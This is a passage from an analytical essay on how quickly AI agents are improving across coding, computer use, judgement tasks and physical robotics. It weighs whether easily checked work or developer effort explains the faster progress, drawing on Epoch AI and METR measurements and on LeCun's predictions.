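Gregory Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has an even scale, as temperature does. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a larger or smaller improvement than going from 20 hours to 40. If he is right, similar doubling times in coding and computer use don't prove that models improved equally at both. They still show that neither field had stalled, which counts against a fixed limit.

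### Where companies put their effort

Agents may be ahead in coding partly because AI companies worked hardest on it. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both fields, and work in both is easy to check, so the acceleration can't show whether the companies' effort or the ease of checking mattered more.

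Another of Epoch's measures is WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Progress on it did not clearly accelerate. Answers can be checked automatically, but Epoch notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working without tools. This weakly suggests that faster progress on a task requires developers' attention as well as an automatic check, though Epoch had too little early data on the benchmark to be sure.

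METR's judgement tasks are the best evidence that how easily work can be checked matters in its own right. Models are weak at designing evaluations, even though AI companies badly want to automate AI research, which includes that work. The lack of an easy and reliable way to score a design explains this weakness better than neglect does.

METR expects nearly all benchmarks to be easier than real work, because their tasks are cheap to run and score, and developers can train models on such tasks. Researchers also tend to build benchmarks for skills they expect models to acquire within a year or two. Fields where nobody expects progress may therefore have no benchmark, so although METR found growth in every field it examined, other fields may have none.

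Figures on how many people use AI at work can mislead in the other direction, because adoption depends on more than what agents can do. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff took up Codex much faster than the models improved. A law firm that doesn't use agents may have good reasons, such as confidentiality, or may never have tried them. The freelance index avoids this problem by testing agents directly on the work.

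### Which predictions have held up

The prediction of a lasting gap has held up poorly for work on a computer. Agents reached human scores on short computer tasks, and the share of freelance projects they completed acceptably rose from almost none to about two in five in little more than a year. A supporter of the explicit-rules view could still say that the remaining projects need a kind of understanding that language models lack, but would have to explain why the same objection didn't apply to the projects agents learned to do in 2026.

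The idea that progress outside software is delayed fits these trends better, but the delay varies with the kind of work. Models have also improved at judgement tasks, but the best ones are only borderline at designing evaluations, while they can complete software tasks that would take a person a working week. How easily work can be checked explains that difference well. It explains the rapid progress on freelance projects less well, unless training on tasks with checks also improves work without them, or developers have found good enough substitutes for checks, such as rubrics.

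AI appears to be improving more slowly at physical work. Tesla's driving system doubled its performance about every 20 months. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that period. METR measured driving differently, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large. METR also estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

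LeCun predicted this, but it also follows from the checkability view, because practice is slow and laborious for robots. When a robot drops a cup, somebody has to sweep up the pieces, and the robot can't practise faster than its arm moves. Writing code doesn't remove this limit, because a program that controls the arm still has to wait for it to move.

Accurate simulators would help test the two explanations. If robots that practise in simulation soon improve at household tasks as quickly as agents improved at coding, the main obstacle was the difficulty of getting enough practice. If they do well in simulation but still fail at the same tasks in real homes, LeCun's claim that they lack an understanding of the physical world will look much stronger.
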